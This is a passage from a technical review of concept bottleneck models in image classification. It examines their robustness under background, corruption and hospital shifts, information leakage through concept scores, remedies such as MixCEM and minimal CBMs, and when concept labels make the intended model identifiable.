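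These two sets of experiments show that concept models are sensitive to the background even when nobody has deliberately added a cue. Neither set includes a standard model, so we can't tell whether one would have lost more accuracy.

### Looking in the right place

CBMs are supposed to protect against changed backgrounds, but this depends on the concept predictor using evidence from the bird itself. Ordinary concept labels don't ensure this, because they name an attribute without giving its location. Yan and colleagues show a CEM that correctly detects a cat's leg even though the strongest evidence it uses is in the background.

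The problem is widespread. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) tested five kinds of supervised CBM on birds and two other image datasets. For each concept, it measured how much of the evidence behind a prediction lay inside the region people had marked for that concept. The share was consistently low, even for models that predicted concepts and labels accurately. These measurements only estimate what a network uses, but they are consistent with the large losses on new backgrounds.

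Yan and colleagues address this by adding the locations of concepts to the training data. They train their model to find its evidence for a concept inside the marked region, and to lower its score for the concept when that region is obscured but barely change it when another part of the image is obscured. The dilution argument has to assume that a model uses the right regions. This model does use them, but training it requires even more annotation.

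A concept model can still rely on the background if the background is one of its concepts, even when its predictor uses the right part of the image to identify each concept. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) describes two concept models for Waterbirds that relied on spurious concepts such as an aquatic background. Retraining them with only the bird concepts raised worst-group performance by 6 to 13 percentage points.

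*Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) also tests a concept model on Waterbirds, separating the bird from the scenery at test time. On 1,000 complete images, the model's worst-group accuracy was 70.5%. This rose to 78.1% when the model received only the regions it had selected as foreground. When it received only the rest of the image, it still correctly classified more than 90% of the birds on their usual backgrounds, but only 30% to 35% of those on unusual ones.

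For comparison, the plain ConvNeXt-tiny in the masking study reached a worst-group accuracy of 81.6% on the full Waterbirds test, and learned masks raised it to 92.7%. The networks and test images differ, so these results aren't a fair comparison of the methods. But on Waterbirds, as on TravelingBirds, the best of these results came from a model that learned which parts of the image to use without concept labels.

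## What happens under other kinds of shift?

When noise or blur degrades the images, CBMs on large pretrained networks lose about as much accuracy as a plain classifier on the same network, and sometimes much more. CBMs trained on bird photographs usually miss a familiar attribute when it appears on a species that normally lacks it. Concept-based models did best in a set of medical tests, where the concept predictors had been trained on separate data.

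### Three ways to fail

In *CONDA* (2025), the final version of the paper that distinguished low-level from concept-level shifts, Choi and colleagues study CBMs that use a foundation model, a large network pretrained on broad data. The foundation model turns an image $x$ into a list of features $\phi(x)$ and stays fixed. Each concept is a direction in the space of features, and its score measures how strongly the features point that way. If the rows of a matrix $C$ hold the concept directions, and $W$ and $b$ are the weights of a linear label predictor, the scores for the classes are

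$$W C\,\phi(x) + b.$$

Such a model can fail in three ways. Its concept predictor can fail under a low-level shift, when noise changes the scores $C\phi(x)$ and the label predictor receives wrong inputs. Its label predictor can fail under a concept-level shift, for example if it has learned to treat the concept "water" as evidence for a waterbird. The concept set can also be incomplete.

Choi and colleagues compared CBMs with two classifiers that use the same features without concepts. The first, a linear probe, is a linear classifier trained directly on $\phi(x)$. The second, a zero-shot classifier, picks the class whose name best matches the image's features, so it needs no training images. The product $WC$ is a table of weights on the features, so this kind of CBM is a linear probe restricted to the concept directions. The restriction should help when the concepts leave out unreliable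 features and hurt when they leave out reliable ones.

None of these CBMs learned from human concept labels on the training images. One used a general bank of concepts whose example images came from an image generator. Another learned its own concepts by maximizing accuracy, and a third took its concepts from GPT-3. The comparison is therefore better evidence about the bottleneck than about concept supervision.

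### Concept scores compared with raw features

The table shows percent accuracy after the shift, first averaged over classes and then for the worst class. Choi and colleagues call the second number "worst-group accuracy", but their groups are whole classes, not combinations of class and background. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs of ten kinds of object, MetaShift changes the context in which objects appear, and Camelyon17 contains tissue images from several hospitals.

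| Shift | Zero-shot | Linear probe | CBM, concept bank | CBM, learned concepts | CBM, GPT-3 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted images (CIFAR-10) | 66.7 / 55.0 | 84.1 / 71.4 | 82.6 / 68.6 | 89.8 / 78.3 | 81.2 / 69.0 |
| Backgrounds (Waterbirds) | 61.1 / 42.5 | 54.1 / 44.7 | 32.0 / 27.8 | 45.0 / 38.7 | 46.2 / 35.3 |
| Context (MetaShift) | 94.7 / 92.8 | 80.4 / 65.3 | 84.5 / 73.9 | 90.5 / 84.8 | 83.7 / 75.4 |
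| New hospitals (Camelyon17) | 84.6 / 76.1 | 93.7 / 89.5 | 89.7 / 86.0 | 95.0 / 93.1 | 91.8 / 87.2 |

The CBMs did worst on Waterbirds. Before the shift, all three were slightly more accurate than the linear probe, at 98% to 99%. Afterwards, all three were less accurate than the probe, and the one with the concept bank scored only 32%, where guessing would give 50%. Its bank contained no concepts that describe birds, so it could use little besides the scenery. On MetaShift, the same three designs beat the linear probe by 3 to 10 points, but none matched the zero-shot classifier.

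The CBM with learned concepts also beat the linear probe on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and at new hospitals. But it was already ahead before the shift, so these results don't show that the bottleneck made it robust. Its lead grew from 3.0 points to 5.7 on CIFAR-10 and shrank from 4.9 to 1.3 at the new hospitals. According to the formula, a linear probe could represent the same function, so the CBM's initial lead probably comes from differences in training.

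### Repairing a model after deployment

Choi and colleagues also propose a way to adapt a CBM using only unlabeled images from the new setting. They label each image with the prediction of the zero-shot classifier or the linear probe, whichever is more confident. The adaptation then has three steps, one for each kind of failure.

It begins by adjusting the concept directions. This requires the mean and covariance of the concept scores for each class in the original training data. Let $D_{\text{own}}$ be the distance between a new image's scores and those recorded for its presumed class, and $D_{\text{other}}$ the average distance to the other classes. The adjustment minimizes

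$$\log \frac{D_{\text{own}}}{D_{\text{other}}}$$

plus a penalty for moving the concept directions far from where they started. The next step retrains the label predictor on the presumed labels. The last step adds a few new concept directions, with label weights of their own, to fill gaps in the concept set.

On Waterbirds, adaptation raised the accuracy of the three CBMs from 32–46% to 61–63%. On MetaShift, all three reached about 94%. Both results are close to the zero-shot classifier's accuracy, as expected, since that classifier supplies many of the presumed labels. Where a CBM was already better than the models that supplied the labels, adaptation made it worse. The CBM with learned concepts fell from 89.8% to 85.1% on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and from 95.0% to 92.5% on Camelyon17. The method therefore mostly brings a CBM to the level of the feature-based classifiers, which is useful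 for someone who wants to keep the concepts as explanations.

Under low-level shifts, most of the improvement came from adjusting the concept directions, which worked better alone than combined with the other steps. Under concept-level shifts, retraining the label predictor was enough. On Waterbirds, the retrained predictor began to count land as evidence for a waterbird. That fits the new images, but it would fail again if the images showed the birds in their usual habitat. The added concepts seem more durable, since three of the five corresponded to feathers, wings and beaks.

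### Noise, blur and dead pixels

Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, traced the damage from low-level shifts through each stage of a CBM. They tested three CBMs built on a frozen CLIP, again without human concept labels. One takes its concepts from crops of training images, and the other two start from concept names. The researchers ran every test image through each model twice, once clean and once with one of ten corruptions, such as noise, motion blur, fog or dead pixels, at five levels of severity.

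At the highest level, average accuracy fell from 70–75% to 27–35% on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes, and from 75–78% to 16–29% on the bird photographs. The highest-scoring concept changed in 82% to 91% of the ImageNet images and 89% to 100% of the bird images. Typically, fewer than two of the top five concepts stayed in the top five. The model still gives a list of concepts as its explanation, so a user may not notice that anything is wrong.

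Scaling concept scores can turn a tiny change into a large one. In one photograph of a cockatoo, dead pixels lowered the top concept's activation from 0.00066 to 0.00058. But this concept normally varies by only about 0.00003 between images, and the model divides by that spread before it predicts the label. The scaled score fell from 4.4 to 1.6, and the predicted species changed to an egret. The problem is worst in the crop-based CBM, whose scores span a very narrow range.

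Zhang and colleagues attribute the damage mainly to the concept scores, because the CLIP features of a corrupted image keep an average cosine similarity of about 0.72 with those of the clean one. But that is an angle of about 44 degrees, and a linear probe on the same features also does worse. At medium severity, the probe lost 23.0 points on ImageNet and the three CBMs lost 22.3 to 24.7, so the concept layer added little to the damage there. On the birds, the probe lost 22.3 points and the CBMs lost 26.9, 35.4 and 40.7, so the concept layer added substantially to the damage. The probe remained more accurate than every CBM on both datasets, with or without corruption.

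Some concepts are much more stable than others. Zhang and colleagues measured the shift of concept $k$ as

$$d_k = \text{average of } \left|a_k(\text{corrupted image}) - a_k(\text{clean image})\right|,$$

where $a_k$ is the concept's score and the average runs over images, corruptions and severities. Most concepts have a small shift, while the most fragile ones in the crop-based CBM move two to three times as far as the bulk. Those fragile concepts came from small, thin, blurry crops, and the stable ones from large, sharp crops of whole objects. The order was similar for all ten corruptions, so a developer doesn't need to know in advance which one will occur.

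When the researchers kept only the most stable concepts and retrained the label predictor on clean images, accuracy on moderately corrupted images rose by 0.7 to 1.3 points on ImageNet and by 1.8 to 9.5 points on birds. Random concept sets of the same size always did worse than the full set. Accuracy on clean images fell by at most half a point, except for one model that lost 1.6 points on birds. The crop-based CBM, which dropped three quarters of its bird concepts, gained the most, but its accuracy of 44.6% was still well below the linear probe's 59.1%.

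### Familiar attributes in new combinations

Instead of degrading images, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025), in *SUB*, changed one concept and tried to keep the rest of the bird the same, for example by giving a Blue Jay a yellow crown. Their benchmark contains 38,400 synthetic images, 50 for each of 768 combinations of 33 species and 32 attributes. (One version of the abstract says 45 attributes, which was the number of candidates before the final checks.)

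Such images are difficult to make because an image generator given the prompt "Blue Jay with a yellow crown" tends to produce an ordinary Blue Jay. These generators start from random noise and remove it step by step. Bader and colleagues generate two images from the same noise, one of a Blue Jay with a yellow crown and one of any bird with a yellow crown. At each step, the generator predicts the noise in both images, and the method averages the two predictions wherever they are similar. It links the images strongly at first and more weakly later, so the first image can acquire the crown and still develop into a Blue Jay. The researchers then discard the second image.

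The researchers generated 500 images for each combination and used a model that answers questions about images to find the 50 that showed the new attribute most clearly. Volunteers then looked at 40 images for each attribute. The researchers dropped any attribute that the volunteers judged clearly correct in fewer than 90% of cases. They also dropped individual combinations whose images changed too much else about the bird.

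Bader and colleagues tested CBMs on the 17 attributes that also belong to the usual 112. The table shows how often each model detected the new attribute, how often it correctly marked the old one as absent, and how accurate its concepts were on ordinary bird photographs.

| Model | New attribute detected | Old attribute reported absent | Concepts on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 40.8% | 51.6% | 96.7% |
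| Joint CBM | 34.3% | 54.0% | 96.9% |
| Independent CBM, labels for each image | 32.8% | 73.6% | 85.3% |
| Joint CBM, labels for each image | 27.1% | 67.1% | 86.0% |
| CBM with a separate network per concept | 0.4% | 100.0% | 79.4% |
| Concept embedding model | 45.7% | 87.2% | 81.3% |
| People | 94.0% | 96.8% | 82.5% |

Bader and colleagues point out that every model detected the new attribute less often than a coin toss would. That comparison is a little unfair to the models, because most concepts are absent from most birds, so a model that is uncertain will often predict "absent". Always predicting "absent" would score 0% in the first column and 100% in the second, and the CBM with separate networks scored almost exactly that. Averaging the two columns corrects for this. The average is between 44% and 53% for the ordinary CBMs, 66% for the concept embedding model and 95% for people.

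The researchers conclude that CBMs infer concepts from the species instead of detecting them in the image. In their main example, a CBM is given a Blue Jay with a yellow crown and predicts exactly the usual Blue Jay attributes. But a model that always did this would score zero in both columns, and the CBMs do not, so they evidently react to the altered birds. Perhaps a new crown or beak makes a bird look more like another species, and the CBMs then predict that species' usual attributes.

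Class-level labels encourage this behavior, but labels for each image did not help. The image labels were noisy and, for the 17 attributes, agreed with the class-level labels only 57.5% of the time, so this comparison doesn't show what accurate labels for each image would achieve.

The synthetic look of the images could cause some errors, but it is unlikely to be the main reason. Bader and colleagues chose the 33 species because an ordinary classifier trained on bird photographs recognized them all perfectly in unaltered images from the same generator. Broader training helps only partly. When six image–text models had to choose the right attribute from a group, such as all crown colors, the best was right 46.8% of the time, compared with 92.4% for people and 9.3% for guessing.

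These results weaken the arguments for both data efficiency and robustness. Both arguments assume that a model can learn "yellow crown" from some species and recognize it on others. If the detector works only on combinations in its training data, the model learns much less about one species from examples of another.

### New hospitals and patient groups

Medical models often have to work on images from hospitals that did not supply their training data. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tested standard networks on x-rays from datasets they had not trained on. All of them did much worse, and the drop in performance depended more on which datasets were used for training and testing than on the network. The question for this report is whether concept supervision reduces that drop.

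CBMs trained with human concept labels still lost much of their accuracy on new datasets in *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification* (He, Tang and colleagues, 2025). One CBM, trained to sort white blood cells into five types using 11 labeled concepts, was 99.8% accurate on held-out cells from the original dataset but only 80.3% and 37.4% accurate on two others. A CBM with a different image network fell from 99.7% to 84.1% and 75.1%. On skin images, where the new dataset had more varied skin tones and rarer diseases, two CBMs fell from 75–78% to 63–66%. The experiments had no standard model for comparison, so we don't know whether concepts reduced the loss.

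Laboratories stain blood cells differently, and the part of the cell that is mostly blue in the training images is pink in one of the new datasets. Because this color is one of the concepts, a different stain changes the correct concept labels even when the type of cell stays the same. Concepts that described only shape would not have this problem.

He and colleagues repair their CBMs with four or eight labeled images per class from the new dataset. They compare each concept's scores on these images with its usual scores for the same class. If a concept's scores are unusual for more than half of the classes, they set the concept to zero. If its scores are unusual for fewer classes and the concept is normally present in them, they double it. With four images per class, this raised the worst result from 37.4% to 55.0%. Ordinary retraining on the same images reached 75.7% but lowered accuracy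 on the original dataset from 99.8% to 63.0%.

The strongest evidence in favor of concepts comes from *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts* (Yang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024). They built ten two-class datasets, five of chest x-rays and five of skin images. In each dataset, the training images of the two classes come from different groups. In one, all the training images of one class come from Barcelona and all those of the other come from Vienna. The test set reverses the pairing, so a model that has learned to recognize the hospital gets almost everything wrong. Other datasets group images by sex, age, race or the patient's position.

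The concept model KnoBo takes its concepts from PubMed, a database of medical research. A language model reads PubMed articles and writes 150 questions such as "Is there lung collapse?" A second language model answers these questions for a separate set of 377,110 x-rays, using the radiologists' reports. The answers are the concept labels for training simple classifiers on top of a frozen image network. Skin images have no such reports, so GPT-4V writes captions for 56,590 of them.

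KnoBo also uses medical knowledge in its label predictor. For each class and concept, a language model decides whether the concept should count for the class ($s = 1$) or against it ($s = -1$). With $N$ classes, $K$ concepts and label weights $w$, training adds the penalty

$$\frac{1}{NK}\sum \left|\tanh(w) - s\right|,$$

which discourages weights with the wrong sign.

The table gives average accuracy in percent on held-out images with the same pairing as in training, on images with the pairing reversed, and on ten other datasets without artificial pairing.

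| Model | X-rays: same | X-rays: reversed | X-rays: ordinary | Skin: same | Skin: reversed | Skin: ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned vision transformer | 96.7 | 17.0 | 70.2 | 95.6 | 47.6 | 84.3 |
| Linear probe | 95.2 | 30.7 | 73.8 | 91.9 | 52.1 | 82.8 |
| Network trained on the concept data, no bottleneck | 86.9 | 55.1 | 67.0 | 88.9 | 59.1 | 77.2 |
| KnoBo's concepts plus a bypass | 95.2 | 30.6 | 74.7 | 92.2 | 52.0 | 81.7 |
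| KnoBo | 89.7 | 58.8 | 73.1 | 86.0 | 70.5 | 78.1 |

When the pairing was reversed, KnoBo beat the fine-tuned transformer by 41.8 points on x-rays and 22.9 on skin images. The gap was largest where the two classes came from different hospitals or datasets. On the Barcelona and Vienna images, KnoBo scored 77.5% and the transformer 10.0%. Adding a bypass, which lets the model use other image information to predict the label, removed nearly all of the benefit.

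The misleading cues still affected KnoBo. On x-rays it averaged 58.8%, only modestly better than guessing, and it scored below 50% when the cue was the patient's age or position. These cues may be hard to separate from disease in any collection of x-rays, since older and bedridden patients tend to have more findings.

Several differences explain why Yang and colleagues found such a large advantage when other researchers did not. The most important is probably that KnoBo's concept predictors were trained on separate images without the artificial pairing. In TravelingBirds, the concept labels were as strongly correlated with the backgrounds as the species labels were. When Yang and colleagues replaced KnoBo's concept predictors with direct comparisons between images and concept text, a combined score for the paired and ordinary datasets fell from 73.7% to 69.9% on x-rays and from 78.2% to 73.4%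 on skin images. Removing the penalty on the label weights lowered the original scores by 2.0 and 0.1 points, respectively.

The choice of concepts matters too. KnoBo's concepts came from medical literature, while the concept bank that failed on Waterbirds described only the scenery. LaBo, another concept model that Yang and colleagues tested, used the misleading training data to help select its concepts and reached only 34.8% on the reversed x-rays.

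The tests also left unusually large room to improve on the standard models, because those models could learn a false cue that perfectly matched the training labels. On the ordinary datasets, KnoBo was slightly less accurate than the linear probe on x-rays and about six points less accurate than the transformer on skin images. In Choi and colleagues' hospital test, the linear probe was slightly more accurate at the new hospitals than at the old ones, so there was no drop in accuracy for concepts to prevent.

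Separate concept examples may also help without a bottleneck. *In-hoc Concept Representations to Regularise Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* (Corbetta, Six Dijkstra and colleagues, 2025) creates them by pasting patches of diseased tissue onto healthy retinal images. For comparison, the researchers paste healthy patches in the same way, so the two sets differ mainly in the disease. They use both sets to find concept directions in a network, then penalize the network when its internal features point away from all of them. The main training images need no concept labels. The researchers report that this improved the detection of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, both with planted false cues and on data from outside the training distribution.

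## Does the gain come from the bottleneck or from the extra labels?

On ordinary test data, the gain comes mostly from the extra labels. Under distribution shift, the little evidence available is mixed. A CBM differs from a standard model in having both concept labels and a bottleneck, so comparing the models cannot show which of these produces the gain. The multitask model is the fairer control because it has the labels but not the bottleneck.

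### The 2020 control

Koh and colleagues trained a multitask model on both the knee x-rays and the birds, trying several weights for the concept labels. They also trained two versions of the standard model, one with a narrow layer that has one unit per concept, like the CBM's, and one without it.

| Model | Concept labels | Label depends only on concept units | Knee error (grades) | Bird error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
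| Standard, no narrow layer | No | No | 0.443 | 17.3% |
| Standard | No | No | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Multitask | Yes | No | 0.425 | 16.2% |
| Joint CBM | Yes | Yes | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Sequential CBM | Yes | Yes | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Independent CBM | Yes | Yes | 0.435 | 24.0% |

The two standard models perform almost identically, so a narrow layer alone has little effect. On the birds, adding concept labels in the multitask model lowers the error by 1.3 percentage points, but requiring the model to predict the species from the concepts alone then raises it by at least 3.7, which more than cancels the gain. Since the concept labels are the same for every photograph of a species, the multitask model's gain must come from learning which species share attributes.

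On the knee data, the multitask model achieves about 70% of the CBM's improvement over the standard model. The remaining difference of 0.007 grades is smaller than the multitask model's variation between training runs, so the bottleneck may have added nothing.

The multitask model's share of the saving in x-rays is harder to estimate, because Koh and colleagues dropped that model from their later experiments. (They were mainly interested in corrections, and correcting one of the multitask model's concepts does not change the label it predicts.) A rough estimate, using the earlier assumptions of an error floor of about 0.41 and an excess squared error that shrinks like $1/n$, is that the multitask model would match the standard model with about 47% of the x-rays, compared with 25% for the CBM. But the runs vary so much that the multitask figure could be anywhere from about 16% to 80%. The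 linear theory doesn't answer the question either, since Hayashi and Sawada's combined error is the same for both designs in the main example.

### Later comparisons

A hybrid CBM gives its label predictor the concept units plus some free units that have no concept labels. Like a multitask model, it benefits from the extra labels without having to rely on the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained hybrid CBMs, ordinary CBMs and a standard model, which was the hybrid design trained without concept labels. The table gives accuracy in percent.

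| Task | Standard | Hybrid CBM | Ordinary CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, 112 concepts | 71.2 | 73.7 | 71.0 |
| Birds, 22 concepts | 71.4 | 72.1 | 56.5 |
| Animals, 85 concepts | 89.2 | 88.2 | 87.5 |
| Animals, 9 concepts | 89.3 | 89.4 | 76.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 143 automatic concepts | 80.8 | 79.1 | 77.0 |
| Faces, 6 concepts | 25.4 | 35.4 | 24.2 |

The ordinary CBM never beats the standard model, but the hybrid clearly beats it on the birds with all concepts and on the faces. The researchers chose the number of free units separately for each model, so small differences mean little, but the ten-point difference on faces is too large to dismiss.

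The face task shows why the labels can help so much. Each class is a combination of eight attributes, six of which serve as concepts. With over 200 classes and fewer than 12,000 training images, many classes have few examples. The network can learn from the concept labels which classes share an attribute, and the data-efficiency claim relies on this sharing. The labels help here without a strict bottleneck. The ordinary CBM is trained on the same labels, but it has no units for the other two attributes, and its advantage disappears.

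A later study, *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), is more favorable to the bottleneck. It starts with networks trained only on the final labels, then compares ways of using concept labels from a separate validation set. Fine-tuning the network as a multitask model gave an AUC of 0.785 on chest x-rays, about the same as the original network's 0.789. A post hoc CBM, which adds a concept layer to the trained network, reached 0.801. Overfitting could explain the difference, because the multitask version retrained the whole network on the validation set, while the post hoc CBM left the image layers unchanged. A CBM trained from scratch scored only 0.765. On animal photographs, the multitask model and the post hoc CBM scored nearly the same.

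*Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts* (2022) reports that, on a driving task, multitask models predicted the action, such as stopping, better than a CBM did, but the CBM was better at predicting the concepts. According to the paper, the results aren't directly comparable.

None of these figures come from shifted data, and Koh and colleagues' test with changed backgrounds did not include a multitask model. Yang and colleagues provide the closest thing to a control under shift, a network without a bottleneck trained on their medical concept data. On test images that reversed the misleading pairing between disease and hospital or patient group, this network achieved 87% of the concept model's gain over a linear probe for x-rays, but only 38% for skin images. The concept model's label weights also drew on medical knowledge, so not all of the remaining gain comes from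 the bottleneck.

Results on TravelingBirds also hint, though more weakly, that robustness doesn't require a strict bottleneck. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that, with all 112 concepts, ordinary, hybrid and probabilistic CBMs all did better than MixCEM on the shuffled backgrounds. The hybrid CBM did so even with its free units.

### How a concept score can carry more than its concept

A CBM's label predictor often receives concept scores, which can leak information beyond the concepts. So a CBM may not predict the label from the concepts alone, although the comparison so far has assumed that it does.

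Suppose ravens and crows match on every concept in the list, including "black wing". A label predictor given only the true concepts could not tell them apart. But suppose the "black wing" score is 4 for ravens and 2 for crows. These scores correspond to probabilities of 98% and 88%, so both correctly count as a yes. The label predictor can then predict "raven" whenever the score is above 3.

Joint training favors this arrangement because it can lower the total loss. Lowering the score from 4 to 2 raises a crow's concept loss by about 0.11, which adds only 0.001 to the total loss at the weight of 0.01 that Koh and colleagues used for birds. Telling the two species apart can lower the label loss by up to 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2.

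The difference between the scores has to come from something in the image. It might be the shape of the beak, which would be a sound clue. But if the ravens in the training data mostly appear on mountains and the crows in towns, the network can also raise the "black wing" score whenever the picture contains a mountain. A raven in a town then gets a score of 2, and the model calls it a crow. The model is still right that this bird has black wings, so a test of concept accuracy would not expose the problem.

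Leakage also undermines the data-efficiency argument. Like a standard model, the network can learn to separate the two scores only from photographs of ravens and crows, so photographs of other black-winged species don't help.

A concept predictor can leak even if it has never seen the final labels. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) shows this with artificial data that have two input features and three concepts. The boundary between the two labels cuts across the concepts, so a model given the true concepts gets only 74.5% of the labels right. The experiment trains a concept predictor on concepts alone, then trains a label predictor on its scores. Although the concept predictor is right only 87.0% of the time, the label predictor gets 95.9% of the labels right, close to the 99.3% of a model that uses the features directly. The scores vary with an input's position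 inside each concept's region, so the label predictor can use them to infer which side of the boundary the input is on.

Koh and colleagues' own results contain signs of leakage. When they gave the knee findings a weight of only 0.01 in joint training, replacing the predicted findings with the radiologists' slightly increased the error. If the units had represented only the findings, the true values should have reduced it. On the birds, giving the label predictor probabilities instead of raw scores raised the joint model's error from 19.9% to 22.4%. They suspect that probabilities make training harder. Another possible reason is that a linear label predictor can tell scores of 4 and 2 apart more easily than the corresponding probabilities, 0.98 and 0.88.

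### How much gets through

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* traces leakage to the training objective. The concept loss requires each unit to contain enough information to predict its concept, but nothing requires the unit to leave out other information. A unit could encode the entire image and still meet the requirement.

The paper measures leakage by withholding some known attributes from the concept list and checking whether the units reveal them anyway. Let $N$ be a withheld attribute, $C$ the true concepts and $Z$ the values of the units. With $H$ for entropy, a measure of uncertainty, the leakage is

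$$\frac{H(N \mid C) - H(N \mid C, Z)}{H(N)}.$$

This is the share of the uncertainty about $N$ that the units remove beyond what the true concepts remove. The researchers estimate it by training one classifier to predict $N$ from $C$ and another to predict $N$ from both $C$ and $Z$.

They also propose a remedy, the minimal CBM, which penalizes any information in a unit beyond its own concept. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty amounts to the squared distance between the score and a fixed target, 3 if the concept is present and −3 if absent. In the example above, it would pull ravens and crows toward the same score. The table shows the minimal CBM with the strongest penalty. MPI3D and Shapes3D contain images of simple objects, generated with known factors such as color and position.

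| Dataset | Leakage, standard | Leakage, CBM | Leakage, minimal CBM | Label accuracy, CBM | Label accuracy, minimal CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 35.0% | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 45.5% | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.8% | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Animals | 1.5% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

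On MPI3D, the CBM identifies an object's shape almost perfectly from concepts that contain very little information about shape. Two designs that apply a bottleneck after the scores are only 24.2% accurate, close to the minimal CBM. About three quarters of the ordinary CBM's accuracy therefore comes from leakage. The concept set is unusually incomplete here, so this is an extreme case. On the birds, with 12 of the 27 attribute groups as concepts, the strongest penalty lowers accuracy by about four points.

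The low leakage figures for birds and animals are weaker evidence against leakage than they seem. All members of a species share the same attributes in these datasets, so the listed concepts probably nearly determine the withheld ones. This leaves little uncertainty about the withheld concepts for the units to reduce.

CBMs also keep information that is irrelevant to the label. On Shapes3D, the CBM's units removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about an object's orientation, which doesn't matter for the task. The standard model's units removed 42.7%, so concept labels exclude some irrelevant information, but far from all of it. The minimal CBM's units removed none of the uncertainty, even with a weak penalty. These experiments use test data like the training data, so they don't measure how much harm the leaked information does after a shift.

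### When correct concepts are not enough

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues measured that harm in models with a side channel, which carries image information around the concepts to make up for missing ones. They tested the models on clean bird photographs and on copies with random specks of noise in up to 10% of the color values. They also corrected the predicted concepts, as an expert might if they could still make out the bird.

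| Model | Clean, no corrections | Noisy, no corrections | Clean, all concepts corrected | Noisy, all concepts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | 71.0% | 14.4% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| Post hoc CBM | 69.0% | 3.8% | 83.5% | 83.8% |
| Post hoc CBM with side channel | 71.8% | 4.3% | 88.1% | 50.3% |

Without corrections, the noise severely reduces the accuracy of all three models. With every concept corrected, the ordinary CBM's label predictor receives fixed values that no longer depend on the image, so it is just as accurate on noisy photographs as on clean ones. The side channel raises the post hoc CBM's accuracy by almost five points on clean photographs but lowers it by more than 33 on noisy ones.

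The researchers call this effect leakage poisoning. Noise changes the information in the side channel into something the label predictor was not trained on, and correcting the concepts does not reverse that change. The result matters even when nobody corrects the concepts. A model with all its concepts corrected behaves like one with a perfect concept predictor, so better concept prediction alone would not make this kind of model robust.

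In a concept embedding model (CEM), the side channel is inside the concepts themselves. The model computes two lists of numbers from the image $x$ for each concept $i$, $c_i^+(x)$ for "present" and $c_i^-(x)$ for "absent", and mixes them according to the predicted probability $\hat{p}_i$:

$$\hat{c}_i = \hat{p}_i\, c_i^+(x) + (1-\hat{p}_i)\, c_i^-(x).$$

A correction sets $\hat{p}_i$ to one or zero. The label predictor then receives the right list, but the numbers in it still depend on the noisy image.

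MixCEM, the researchers' remedy, splits each list into a fixed part $\bar{c}_i$, which is the same for every image, and an image-specific part $r_i(x)$:

$$c_i^{\pm}(x) = \bar{c}_i^{\pm} + \left(1 - H(\hat{p}_i)\right) r_i^{\pm}(x).$$

Here $H(\hat{p}_i)$ is the uncertainty of the concept prediction in bits. The image-specific part keeps about 92% of its strength at a probability of 0.99, 53% at 0.9, and none at 0.5. Concept predictions tend to become less certain on noisy images, so the image-specific part weakens when it is most likely to do harm. Training also includes a loss for predicting the label from the fixed parts and the true concepts alone, and it randomly drops image-specific parts so the model learns to work without them.

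On clean bird photographs with only 22 concepts, MixCEM was as accurate as a CEM, at about 74.5%. With 5% noise and no corrections, MixCEM scored 29.7% and the CEM 24.1%, and above 10% noise MixCEM had no advantage. MixCEM helps much more when someone corrects the concepts. On images shrunk to a quarter of their size, MixCEM with all concepts corrected was up to about 20 points more accurate than a CEM. In another test, models trained on handwritten digits had to judge whether the sum of 11 digits was above a threshold, with the identities of five digits as concepts. When the models were tested on photographed house numbers with all concepts corrected, MixCEM's AUC was about 31 points higher than the CEM's and 3 points higher than a probabilistic CBM's.

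The gate depends on uncertainty, which is a poor guide to whether a clue is spurious. A forest path is a familiar background even behind the wrong bird, so the model may be confident in its concept predictions while the path misleads it. This may be why MixCEM did worse than ordinary CBMs on the shuffled backgrounds of TravelingBirds when all the concepts were available. When only a quarter of the concepts were available and all of them were corrected, MixCEM was more than ten points more accurate on those images than IntCEM, a CEM trained to make better use of corrections. But when concepts are missing, corrections don't always raise MixCEM's accuracy to its level on unshifted images, because closing the side channel also removes the information it was meant to supply.

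## Do concept labels pin down the intended model?

Concept labels can force the concept predictor to output the intended concepts, but they don't determine what the label predictor does with combinations of concepts that never occur in training. A CBM can therefore predict every concept correctly, without leakage, and still predict the wrong label after a shift.

Concept labels pin down the intended model if every model that fits the data perfectly has the intended concepts and label rule, up to harmless relabeling. This property is called identifiability. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, worked out when concept models have it. They ignored sample size and studied what a model could still get wrong if it fitted its training distribution perfectly.

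### A model as two maps

Let $g$ be the true concepts of an input. The concept predictor amounts to a map $\alpha$ from true concepts to learned ones, and the label predictor to a map $\beta$ from learned concepts to the label. If $\beta^*$ is the true label rule, a model fits the training data perfectly when

$$\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta^*(g)$$

for every combination $g$ that occurs in training.

The intended model has $\alpha(g) = g$ and $\beta = \beta^*$. Some departures from it are harmless. For example, a unit could output 1 for no bone spur and 0 for a bone spur, as long as the label predictor accounts for the swap. Bortolotti and colleagues allow any reordering of the concepts and any one-to-one renaming of a concept's values, provided $\beta$ undoes the change. Every other pair of maps that fits perfectly is a joint reasoning shortcut.

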